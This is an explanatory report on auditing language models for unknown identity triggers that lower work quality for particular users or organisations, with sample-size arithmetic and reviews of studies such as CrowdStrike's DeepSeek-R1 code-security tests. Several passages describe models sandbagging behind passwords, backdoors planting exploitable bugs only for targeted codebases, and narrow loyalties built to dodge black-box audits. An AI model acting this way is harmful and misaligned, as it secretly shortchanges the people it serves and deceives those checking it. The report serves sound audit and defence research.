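# Searching for unknown identity triggers of conditional model underperformance

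## What the auditor is looking for

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, bases its answer on all the text it is given. Besides the task, that text often contains cues about the person who set it, such as a job title, a company name at the top of a file, or a regional turn of phrase. These cues can change how good the answer is. An *identity trigger* is a cue about who the user is, or for whom the work is done, that changes how the model behaves. *Conditional underperformance* is when that change makes the work worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) uses the term for a model that performs worse under certain conditions than it can. The *disfavoured party* is whoever receives the worse work.

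Researchers have measured this effect for groups they picked beforehand. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with the same models' answers without a biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, all long since superseded. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, all three models scored significantly lower when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native speaker of English. An auditor who suspects that a model does worse work for some users, but doesn't know which ones, has a different and much larger problem.

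### An invented case

Suppose a company sells a coding model. Under a fixed scoring rule, 20% of its answers are faulty; this share is its *defect rate*. For one organisation, the trigger, the defect rate is 30%. The auditor has a list of 10,000 identities, called *candidates*, and does not know which one is the trigger.

An ordinary benchmark reports an average. If one request in 10,000 comes from the disfavoured organisation, that average is

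0.9999 × 20% + 0.0001 × 30% = 20.001%

so the harm moves it by 0.001 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, more than a thousand times as much. To bring the sampling error down to the size of the effect, the auditor would have to score 1.6 billion answers. Even this flatters the benchmark, since it assumes that the organisation turns up in the test as often as it does in real use. A benchmark whose tasks never name a client would not move at all.

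The organisation itself is hardly better placed to notice the underperformance. Its engineers see three bad answers in ten instead of two, but they have no baseline to compare that rate with.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes an attack that relies on the same arithmetic. In its scenario, set in late 2028, a coding agent adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American codebase, and the rate of bugs stays within the normal range for AI-written software. In a variant, the trigger requires both an American codebase and a particular company name, so it stays dormant during the developer's own tests. A trigger that requires two or more conditions at once is a *conjunctive trigger*.

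### Planted and emergent triggers

A *planted* identity trigger is one that someone put into a model on purpose, for instance by adding doctored examples to its training data, while an *emergent* trigger arises as a side effect of training that nobody aimed at any group. The differences that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found look emergent. The researchers suggest two possible causes, biased training data and human raters who reward answers that match their own beliefs during training, but they tested neither. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike likewise considers it plausible that the weaker code one Chinese model wrote for politically sensitive clients was an accident.

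A planted trigger is a kind of *backdoor*. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, defines a backdoor attack as one that implants a target behaviour which activates when a trigger is present. Most search experiments use planted triggers because a researcher who planted the trigger can check whether the search found it.

Unfortunately, researchers tend to plant triggers with strong effects. AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, includes a model that gives only favourable feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else. This is an identity trigger that affects the quality of work. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used only AuditBench models whose hidden behaviour appeared in more than half of the answers to trigger prompts, with a gap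 to an unaltered model of more than 20 percentage points even at the lower end of the confidence interval. The invented coding model, at 30% with a gap of 10 points, would fail both requirements. Taylor and colleagues had a lower requirement for their underperforming models, a gap of at least 10 points on one task, which the invented model just meets.

### Testing a name and searching for one

Suppose someone suspects that a particular organisation's name triggers the underperformance. The auditor writes a set of coding tasks and runs each one twice, once with the name in the prompt and once with a *matched control*, which is the same prompt with the identity cue removed or replaced by a comparable one. Replacing the cue is often better because any company name might make a model write longer or more formal code, and using a similar company's name separates the effect of this particular name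 from the effect of including any name. The auditor then compares the defect rates of the two sets of runs.

Without a suspected organisation, the auditor has to make 10,000 comparisons. If each carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 500 organisations that get normal work will look disfavoured. The model may not disfavour any organisation, and if it does disfavour one, that organisation may not stand out among the false alarms.

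Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much it helps auditors to know whom a model favours. They trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help him. They then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know the politician could hardly tell the trained models from unmodified ones, even when they knew the activation condition (the user's extreme views). Knowing his name improved detection, though it stayed low.

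Their samples were small, and the hidden behaviour was obvious whenever it appeared. A somewhat higher rate of coding faults is less obvious and is unlikely to be easier to find. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could in principle test every pairing of a possible principal with a possible activation condition, but that this becomes infeasible for even a moderately broad set. The set of possible identities is far broader than a list of politicians.

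Two more terms come from the same experiment. A *near miss* is an input that resembles the trigger but does not set off the behaviour, such as the right kind of user talking about the wrong politician. *Selectivity* is the share of near misses on which the model behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger got high selectivity by including near misses in the training data. When they left these out, the model also showed the behaviour for some other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the original. An emergent trigger has not been narrowed by this kind of training, so similar parties may well set off the behaviour too, which would give a searcher more inputs that reveal it.

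### Why a textbook backdoor is easier to find

*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes the textbook form of the attack, in which the attacker ties a trigger to a target label and the model behaves normally on everything else. The idea comes from image recognition. Lamerton and Roger trained a language-model version for comparison, in which an odd sentence about being fed up with a sunset makes the model output a declaration of love for the politician. An auditor who stumbles on that sentence needs no statistics, because the output is fixed, bizarre, and appears practically every time.

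The invented coding model has no such output, because a faulty function written for the disfavoured organisation looks like a faulty function written for anyone else. Taylor and colleagues saw this problem in a contest between two teams. One team trained a model, code-named Cedar, to imitate the answers of a weaker model unless a password was present, so its mistakes were the kind made by a model that really is weak. The other team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and in the first phase it relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

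The effect is also a shift in probability. The disfavoured organisation gets faulty answers 30% of the time, compared with 20% for others. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 1 in 10,000 that a candidate is the disfavoured party. A faulty answer is 1.5 times as likely if it is, so one faulty answer raises the odds to 1.5 in 10,000. A sound answer is 0.875 times as likely (70% against 80%), so one sound answer then lowers them to about 1.3 in 10,000. If the candidate is the disfavoured party, reaching even odds takes about 330 answers on average, assuming the auditor already knows both defect rates.

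The trigger itself is a meaning, which can be worded in many ways. The invented organisation might appear as a name in the instructions, an email domain, a licence header or the name of an internal software library. Work on planted triggers suggests that models generalise across wordings. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a model to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a phrase about something looking like a duck. The exact phrase produced harmful answers 17.5% of the time, and a version about quacking, which the model had not seen in training, produced them 23.8% of the time. In *ToxScreen*, one trigger is the name Joe Biden, which never occurs in the poisoned training data.

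When a trigger is a concept rather than a fixed string, a searcher doesn't have to find the exact wording, which is an advantage over looking for a password. But *Propaganda AI* (2025) points out that such triggers escape detectors that look for suspicious tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that they also leave a more diffuse trace inside the model, which would make them harder to remove.

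The auditor also can't assume that different ways of signalling an identity have the same effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models, holding the task constant while the user either stated an identity or wrote the instruction in a dialect associated with it. When the user said he was Black, refusals rose and the answers moved further from the reference text, but when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers moved closer. The dialect prompts were synthetic and the task was a single sentence, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding. Still, the reversal suggests that testing each candidate identity with one stock phrase could miss a trigger.

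### What the auditor may have to work with

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. *White-box access* adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a "grey-box" level between the two, which includes the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that runs another firm's model and has the logs and system prompts but not the weights. Stating exactly what the auditor has access to is safer than relying on the term.

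| What the auditor has | What it opens | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Paired tests of candidates, automated auditing agents, questioning the model | Every answer costs a query |
| Usage logs | Comparing defect rates across real customers | Customers bring different tasks |
| Output probabilities | Measuring a shift directly instead of by repeated sampling | The fault must show in particular tokens |
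| Weights and activations | Trigger inversion, reading internal signals, further training | Many methods need a hint of what to look for |
| A clean reference model | Finding prompts on which the two models differ | Models also differ for innocent reasons |
| Training data | Screening for examples that plant a trigger | An emergent trigger may have no telltale example |

Output probabilities are of limited use here. They let an evaluator estimate how often a model picks option B without drawing hundreds of samples. But a missing permission check is a property of a whole program, so an evaluator can't detect it from the probability of any single token.

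An auditor with access to the model's weights can use the largest family of methods. One of these, *trigger inversion*, reconstructs an unknown trigger by optimising an input until it produces the suspected behaviour, so the auditor needs a behaviour to optimise towards. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) object more generally that existing detectors assume a known trigger shape, access to the poisoned training set or labelled examples of the behaviour. Their method instead requires a *clean reference model*, a comparable model assumed to lack the hidden behaviour. They train it to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two models still disagree.

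Taylor and colleagues restored full performance in their underperforming models by training them further on a single correct demonstration, but it had to come from the task on which the model underperformed. Demonstrations from other tasks did little. By analogy, an auditor may need demonstrations that contain the disfavoured organisation's name, which the auditor doesn't know.

Searching the training data would often be the most direct way to find a planted trigger. Lamerton and Roger found that an automated monitor picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small fraction of the data. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to training data as highly limited.

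### Refusals and missing ability

A model can also fail a user by declining to answer. The user notices a refusal and can go elsewhere, but a subtle bug goes into production unnoticed, so the auditor needs to count the two separately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused. Claude Opus refused less-educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, against 3.61% for the control with no biography.

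Leaving refusals out of an audit can even reverse its conclusion. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) had ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models judge how far to believe people who reported something. The models declined to judge more often when the person was described at all, and most often when the description included a racial identity. Among the people the models did judge, those described as Black received slightly more trust, so an audit of the completed judgements alone would have found a small advantage for them. Similarly, if the invented coding model turned away the organisation's hardest requests, its defect rate on the remainder could drop below 20% while the service got worse.

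Poor work may also mean that the model cannot do any better. If the organisation writes in an obscure programming language, a 30% defect rate might be the best the model can manage for anyone who uses it. Researchers studying *sandbagging*, where a model conceals its abilities during a test, have looked for signs that distinguish withheld ability from missing ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one from clinical psychology. Someone who scores significantly below chance on a multiple-choice test must know the right answers to avoid them. However, the small models told to underperform did not score significantly below chance, and shifted towards a favourite answer position instead. A 10-point rise in coding faults would also be far too small to meet such a threshold.

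The matched control does this job better. If the defect rate falls to 20% when the name is removed from the same task in the same language, the model had the ability all along. In this one respect, the identity case is easier for the auditor than the sandbagging experiments, whose models underperform by default and show their real ability only to someone with the password. The invented model works normally for 9,999 candidates out of 10,000, so the auditor can see its ability from the start.

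## Measuring whether one named group gets worse work

Comparing an organisation's name with a matched control only works if the auditor chooses suitable tasks, runs both versions of each task several times, and scores the answers without knowing which version produced them. A mistake at any step can create a false difference or hide a real one.

### Setting up the comparison

The tasks should be ones that the model sometimes gets wrong. If it nearly always succeeds, a modest drop in quality won't produce enough extra faults to measure, and if it nearly always fails, its work can't get much worse. The identity also has to be irrelevant to the task. A hospital and a games studio may have good reason to want different code, so writing different code for them may be appropriate.

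An audit's result can depend on whether the control prompt names no identity or a comparable one. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models 1,055 programming problems, once with no information about the user and once with each of 18 descriptions of the developer, which varied nationality, gender and experience. The descriptions lowered the correctness of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.54 percentage points on average. All 18 raised the correctness of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, by between 3.4% and 5.7%, so an auditor who compared just one of these groups with the no-description prompt might mistake a general improvement for favouritism towards that group.

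The auditor repeats each prompt because a model's answer varies from run to run. The consulting firm Booz Allen notes in the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code* that a single answer is only one sample from the distribution of answers the model could give.

Missing answers can leave the two versions with different mixes of tasks. GPT-OSS-120B often ran out of space before finishing, mostly on hard problems, and Gupta and colleagues had to discard 275 answers to the neutral prompt but only 177 to 228 for each description. If one version of a task yields no usable answer, the auditor should exclude the other version too, and count such failures separately, as with refusals.

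Even with the prompt hidden, a scorer can sometimes infer the user's identity from the response. In the same study, up to 65% of responses contained some marker of identity, such as the greeting "Namaste". To make the scoring blind, the auditor also has to remove these markers from the code and its comments. Automatic tests avoid the problem because they only check whether the program gives the right output, but they miss the many security flaws that don't affect the output.

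### Comparing paired answers

Suppose the auditor runs 100 tasks on the invented coding model, once with the organisation's name and once with the control, and gets these results:

| | Control answer sound | Control answer faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Named answer sound** | 65 | 5 |
| **Named answer faulty** | 15 | 15 |

The defect rate is 30% with the name and 20% without it. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes/no outcomes, ignores the 80 tasks on which both answers got the same score. If the name made no difference, the other 20 tasks would split between the two versions like coin tosses. A split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. With larger numbers, the auditor can use the formula

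(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Here it gives 10² ÷ 20 = 5, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 30 faults in 100 answers with 20 in 100 would get a p-value of about 10%, which most people would not count as evidence of a difference. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard under either version, and comparing each task with itself removes this variation. Pairing would not help if two answers to the same task agreed no more often than answers to different tasks.

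McNemar's test requires one pair per task. If the auditor runs each task five times per version, the answers to a task resemble each other, so the auditor can't treat them as five independent pairs. Instead, the auditor calculates each task's defect rate in each version, takes the difference, and tests whether the average difference across tasks is zero.

### How many answers it takes

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two defect rates p₁ and p₂, and leaving pairing aside, the number of answers the auditor needs for each version is roughly

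n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the auditor accepts, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. For the invented model, with rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives about 290 answers per version. If the pairs disagree as rarely as in the table above, about 155 pairs are enough. Smaller differences take many more answers to detect, because the squared gap is in the denominator. A rise from 20% to 25% takes almost 1,100 answers per version.

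An auditor who tests many names also has to guard against false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk, here 5%, by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Gupta and colleagues tested 18 descriptions, so they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.0028. For 10,000 candidates, the threshold is 5 in a million, and the auditor needs about 1,080 answers per version from the invented model, compared with 290 for a single candidate. That is less than four times as many per candidate, but the total is 10.8 million answers, which screening in stages can reduce.

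A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged candidates. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, used it on 30.73 million programs from seven models, each told to adopt a gender, a country or an occupation. Before any correction, country seemed to matter most in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They then shuffled the identity labels within each task 1,000 times and found that the typical spread between countries was no larger than chance alone would produce. Each country had fewer answers, so its average was noisier. An auditor who picked the lowest-scoring countries for further study would have picked them mostly because of noise.

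Eren and colleagues also tested whether some identities get less correct code, and found little evidence that they do. The seven models wrote slightly different code for different occupations, but no occupation consistently ranked near the bottom for correctness. The study didn't measure security, so it doesn't rule out an effect there. It also assigned the identities to the model as roles to play, rather than to the user.

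### Early results on users' education

The 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues shows what can happen when the control is a prompt with no biography. In one experiment, the researchers wrote closely matched biographies that differed in education and country, and put them before 1,000 science exam questions. These are the shares of correct answers for two of the models:

| User | Claude Opus | Llama 3-8B |
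|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Every biography lowered Llama 3's score relative to the bare prompt, so the 21-point drop for educated Americans doesn't by itself show that the model disfavours them. Low education can't explain the drop either, because less educated Americans did better than more educated ones. Claude's results look more like a conjunctive trigger, which depends on two traits together. With lower education, its score fell by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Some of that drop may be refusals, because the researchers counted a refused question as not correct.

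In a separate experiment with highly educated users, Claude also scored lower for Iranians on both benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries. The study's findings about users outside the United States therefore depend heavily on the model and the country. The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. For instance, the less educated Russian describes his village and old car in broken English.

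Perez and colleagues claimed in 2022 that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) failed to reproduce this effect. The study tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, on 750 reasoning tasks, adding "very educated" and "very uneducated" biographies before the tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and neither drop was significant (p = .20 and .27).

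The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vaugrante and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions behind the original claim, and a model that goes along with an uneducated user's false beliefs has less opportunity to do so on arithmetic. Their overall test also combined all six models. If one model lost 8 points and the others lost none, the combined drop would be only 1.3 points. An auditor who averages over models, tasks or users can likewise miss an effect that only one combination triggers.

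### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The published experiment closest to the invented case is CrowdStrike's, described in November 2025. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, and ran the open weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. In the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request, they told the model who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times under each of 121 such configurations, for a total of 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

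DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no identity. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of answers had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

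DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write programs for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, and it refused only in the final answer. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

The Washington Post had published other figures from this research in September. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* both relay them. The refusal rate for Falun Gong is the same, 45%, and the rate for the Islamic State is 61%. The defect rates look inconsistent with the November ones until one lines up the prompts:

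| Who the code was for | Flawed answers | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 19% | November |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | September |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | November |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | September |

The second figure is the rate for requests that mention a control system, although The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives it as the rate for "standard responses". If all four figures come from the same data, this rate is also the right baseline for Tibet. Mentioning a control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points, and mentioning Tibet accounts for the other 4.4.

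### Whether 250 answers were enough

Each configuration had 50 × 5 = 250 answers. Here is how many the formula requires for 80% power, with the Bonferroni correction:

| Number of tests | 19% against 27.2% | 22.8% against 27.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 1,520 |
| 121 | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,070 | 7,650 |

With 250 answers per version, a single test has a 59% chance of detecting the larger gap, between 19% and 27.2%. Correcting for 121 configurations reduces that chance to 9%. The observed gap would have a p-value of about 0.03, far above the corrected threshold of 0.0004. The gap between the control system and the control system in Tibet amounts to 57 flawed answers against 68, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Accounting for pairing, which these calculations ignore, could make the tests more sensitive. CrowdStrike calls several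 of its effects statistically significant but names neither the test nor any correction.

Refusals reduce the number of answers further. CrowdStrike probably calculated the Islamic State figure of 42.1% from the answers that remained after refusals, because no whole number of answers out of 250 gives that percentage. At a refusal rate of 61%, about 100 answers would remain.

CrowdStrike could detect smaller differences by pooling answers across contexts. Its list contains 13 named organisations and 12 more general contexts. Combining each general context with nine geopolitical labels (one of them blank) gives exactly the remaining 108 configurations. Pooling would give a label such as "based in Tibet" 12 × 250 = 3,000 answers, to compare with another 3,000 from the same contexts without a label. If the answers were independent, a single test could detect a difference of about 3 percentage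 points. CrowdStrike may have pooled its data in a similar way, since it attributes its effects to mentions of Tibet in general.

Pooling works well if the label has a similar effect in every context. If the Tibet label mattered only for control systems, the 4.4-point effect would shrink to less than 0.4 points in the pooled comparison, and the test would almost certainly miss it. An auditor looking for a conjunctive trigger therefore can't rely on pooling alone.

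The 3,000 answers also come from only 50 tasks. Each task appears with and without the label, so differences in difficulty cancel out, but the label may do more damage on some tasks than on others. If its effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 50 tasks has a standard error of at least 15 ÷ √50 = 2.1 points, and the test reaches 80% power only for effects of about 6 points or more. The auditor can lower this minimum standard error by writing new tasks, but not by repeating the old ones. The minimum disappears only if the auditor cares about just those 50 tasks.

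### When the scorer is a language model

To check the language model that rated the code, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers by hand. The model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, making eight mistakes. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 83% and 95%.

If a judge makes mistakes equally often on both versions, a real difference between them looks smaller. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 91% of faulty programs and 91% of sound ones. On the invented model, the measured defect rate would be 25.4% for the control and 33.6% for the disfavoured organisation, so the real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2 points. The auditor would then need about 480 answers per version instead of 290.

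Mistakes that are more common in one version are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. If the judge wrongly flags 9% of sound programs in the control but 14% of those written for a certain group, and the true defect rate is 20% for both, the group's rate will look 4 points higher. That is nearly as large as the effect of Tibet. The judge might do this because it has its own associations with the name, which is why blind scoring matters, or because the code for that group is longer or more unusual. Checking 85 answers can't rule this out, since it covers fewer than one answer per configuration.

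The judge's reported F1 score of 0.89 combines the share of flagged programs that were really vulnerable with the share of vulnerable programs that the judge caught. The judge made eight mistakes on 85 programs, so an F1 of 0.89 means that at least 31 of the programs were vulnerable. That is more than a third, well above DeepSeek-R1's 19% baseline. The check may have included weaker models or used a looser definition of "vulnerable" than the headline results. If so, it is less informative about how well the judge recognises severe flaws.

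An auditor can do better by having people check a few hundred answers, half from each version, and comparing the judge's mistakes between the two.

### Why the code got worse

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code for particular groups. It notes that Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". Training the model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, and that association may have spread to its code. CrowdStrike suggests this may be *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

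The September reports included two other explanations, that DeepSeek might be sabotaging the work on government orders or that the training data might contain worse code from places like Tibet. A Slashdot commenter suggested instead that any odd, irrelevant detail distracts the model, and that a request from the Monty Python film crew might get equally bad work.

Better controls could separate some of these explanations. If poor training data is the cause, the model should also write worse code for a client in Bhutan, which is less politically charged in China. If distraction is the cause, the model should also write worse code for the Monty Python request. Neither control would distinguish deliberate sabotage from an accidental political association, because both explanations predict worse code for the same groups.

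### Later tests

There appears to be no published rerun of CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1. The nearest follow-up is a May 2026 study in which Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, with about 130% more vulnerabilities than for a neutral user. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the fewest vulnerabilities of all.

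Booz Allen's finding supports the general claim that an identity can affect code security, but not CrowdStrike's specific results. Booz Allen tested a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, and found somewhat more flaws in code for the US government, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that American clients got the most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests. The 130% figure is an increase in the number of vulnerabilities, not in the share of faulty answers, and a longer program has more room for vulnerabilities. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that political or institutional keywords in them may change the output on their own. A matched control naming another country's government would help test that objection.

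Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, and that code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If the baseline defect rate were 20%, a 19% increase would add less than 4 percentage points, and an auditor would need nearly 1,900 answers per version to detect it reliably.

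In all these security tests, the testers used politics as a guide to which names to try. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the biases it looked for were fairly easy to anticipate. An auditor with 10,000 ordinary companies to check has no such guide. CrowdStrike's list included 13 named organisations, including itself, but its write-up gives no separate results for any of them.

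## How many possible triggers there are

Without politics as a guide, the auditor must first decide what counts as a possible trigger. The number of possible triggers depends most on how many conditions a trigger may combine.

### Combinations of attributes

Suppose the auditor describes users by 30 attributes, such as country, industry and job title, with 10 possible values each. If the trigger is a single value, such as "Taiwan" for the country, there are 30 × 10 = 300 candidates. If it is a pair of values, such as a bank in Taiwan, there are 435 pairs of attributes and 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of values for each pair, which makes 43,500 candidates. For triples, there are 4,060 × 1,000 = 4.06 million candidates.

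With k attributes of v values each, the number of possible triggers with t conditions is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) = k! ÷ (t! × (k − t)!) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of k. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use this formula to count the combinations of settings that a software tester has to cover. A fourth condition raises the count to 274 million. If a trigger may have any number of conditions, each attribute either has one of its 10 values or doesn't matter, so there are 11³⁰ − 1 candidates, or about 1.7 × 10³¹.

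Software testers also have to decide how many conditions to test in combination, and Kuhn and colleagues collected data on how many it takes to cause real failures. In a NASA database, 67% of failures involved only one condition, and 98% involved at most three. In network security software, only 17% involved a single condition, and 62% involved at most two. No failure in the systems they reviewed involved more than six.

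An emergent trigger might follow the same pattern, since it is also an accident. However, ordinary software is a loose analogy for a language model. The data provide little reassurance about planted triggers, because an attacker chooses the number of conditions and has a reason to add more.

### Named organisations

Organisations are easier to count because registers list them. The Legal Entity Identifier is a code that identifies organisations in financial transactions and elsewhere. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports over 3.1 million active codes worldwide. Many organisations have no code. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) counts 5,516,377 companies in the United Kingdom alone, including some that don't trade.

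Any such list also goes out of date. Companies House recorded 192,287 new companies between April and June 2026, more than 2,000 a day. If the only concern is a trigger tied to a particular name, the auditor can leave out companies founded after the model's training ended. But a newer company could still fall into a disfavoured category, such as a country or industry.

The count grows again if the trigger also depends on the request. With 10 types of task, 5 languages and 4 ways of indicating the organisation, each organisation has 200 variants. The 10,000 organisations in the invented case become 2 million candidates, and the 3.1 million registered ones become 620 million.

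### Meanings and strings of tokens

These numbers are small compared with the number of possible passwords. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ strings of L tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens and 10⁵⁰ strings of ten. Most of these strings are gibberish, and many of the rest express the same few ideas in different words, so the number of distinct meanings is much smaller.

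Identity triggers are also harder to enumerate, because no program can list every possible meaning the way it can list every three-token string. The auditor chose the 30 attributes, and if the trigger is something else, such as being in a lawsuit with the model's developer, none of the 4.06 million triples contains it. Adding more values to the existing attributes would not help.

Strings are also easy to tell apart, whereas meanings overlap. The auditor can only test a meaning by writing it down, and the text will suggest other things too. "A hospital in Lhasa" conveys an industry and a place, but it also suggests a language, a likely level of funding and a political dispute. If the code gets worse, the auditor still has to work out which of these caused it.

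### The cost of testing every candidate

Testing all 10,000 organisations takes 10.8 million answers with their names in the prompt, and the matched controls take another 10.8 million. These are the corresponding figures for other lists, if the trigger always raises the defect rate from 20% to 30%:

| Candidates | Answers per candidate, per version | Total per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 suspected organisation | 290 | 290 |
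| 300 single values | 785 | 235,000 |
| 10,000 organisations | 1,080 | 10.8 million |
| 43,500 pairs of values | 1,200 | 52 million |
| 3.1 million registered organisations | 1,560 | 4.8 billion |
| 4.06 million triples of values | 1,580 | 6.4 billion |
| 620 million variants | 2,000 | 1.2 trillion |

The middle column grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. As N grows, the Bonferroni correction pushes the threshold, z₁, further into the tail of the bell curve. The tail shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z₁² only has to grow with the logarithm of N. The number of answers per candidate depends on (z₁ + z₂)², so it also grows with the logarithm, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 200 answers.

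The total grows at least in proportion to N, because an answer written for one organisation gives no information about the others. If each answer costs one US cent, including the scoring, testing the 10,000 organisations and their controls would cost about $216,000, which a large AI company could afford. Testing the 3.1 million registered organisations would cost nearly $97 million.

The auditor also has to decide whether to test task types separately. Suppose the invented model writes worse code for the organisation only when the task involves passwords, which is one of ten task types. If the auditor mixes the types evenly, the average gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, and the auditor needs about 95,000 answers per version for each organisation. Testing each type separately takes about 12,700, even though it raises the number of candidates to 100,000. But if the trigger applies to every task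 type, mixing them takes only 1,080. The auditor faces the same choice for languages and wordings, and has to make it without knowing how narrow the trigger is.

### Whether a clever algorithm can avoid the count

An auditor with usage logs might hope to find the disfavoured party without checking each candidate separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied a closely related problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their auditor sees a random sample of people, with each person's attributes and a classifier's yes/no decision, and looks for any subgroup whose rate of "yes" decisions differs from the overall rate.

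They give an example in which checking one attribute at a time fails. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a classifier gives a positive label to all black men and all white women, and to no one else. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, but no black woman does. An auditor therefore can't always save work by checking each attribute alone and then combining only the suspicious ones.

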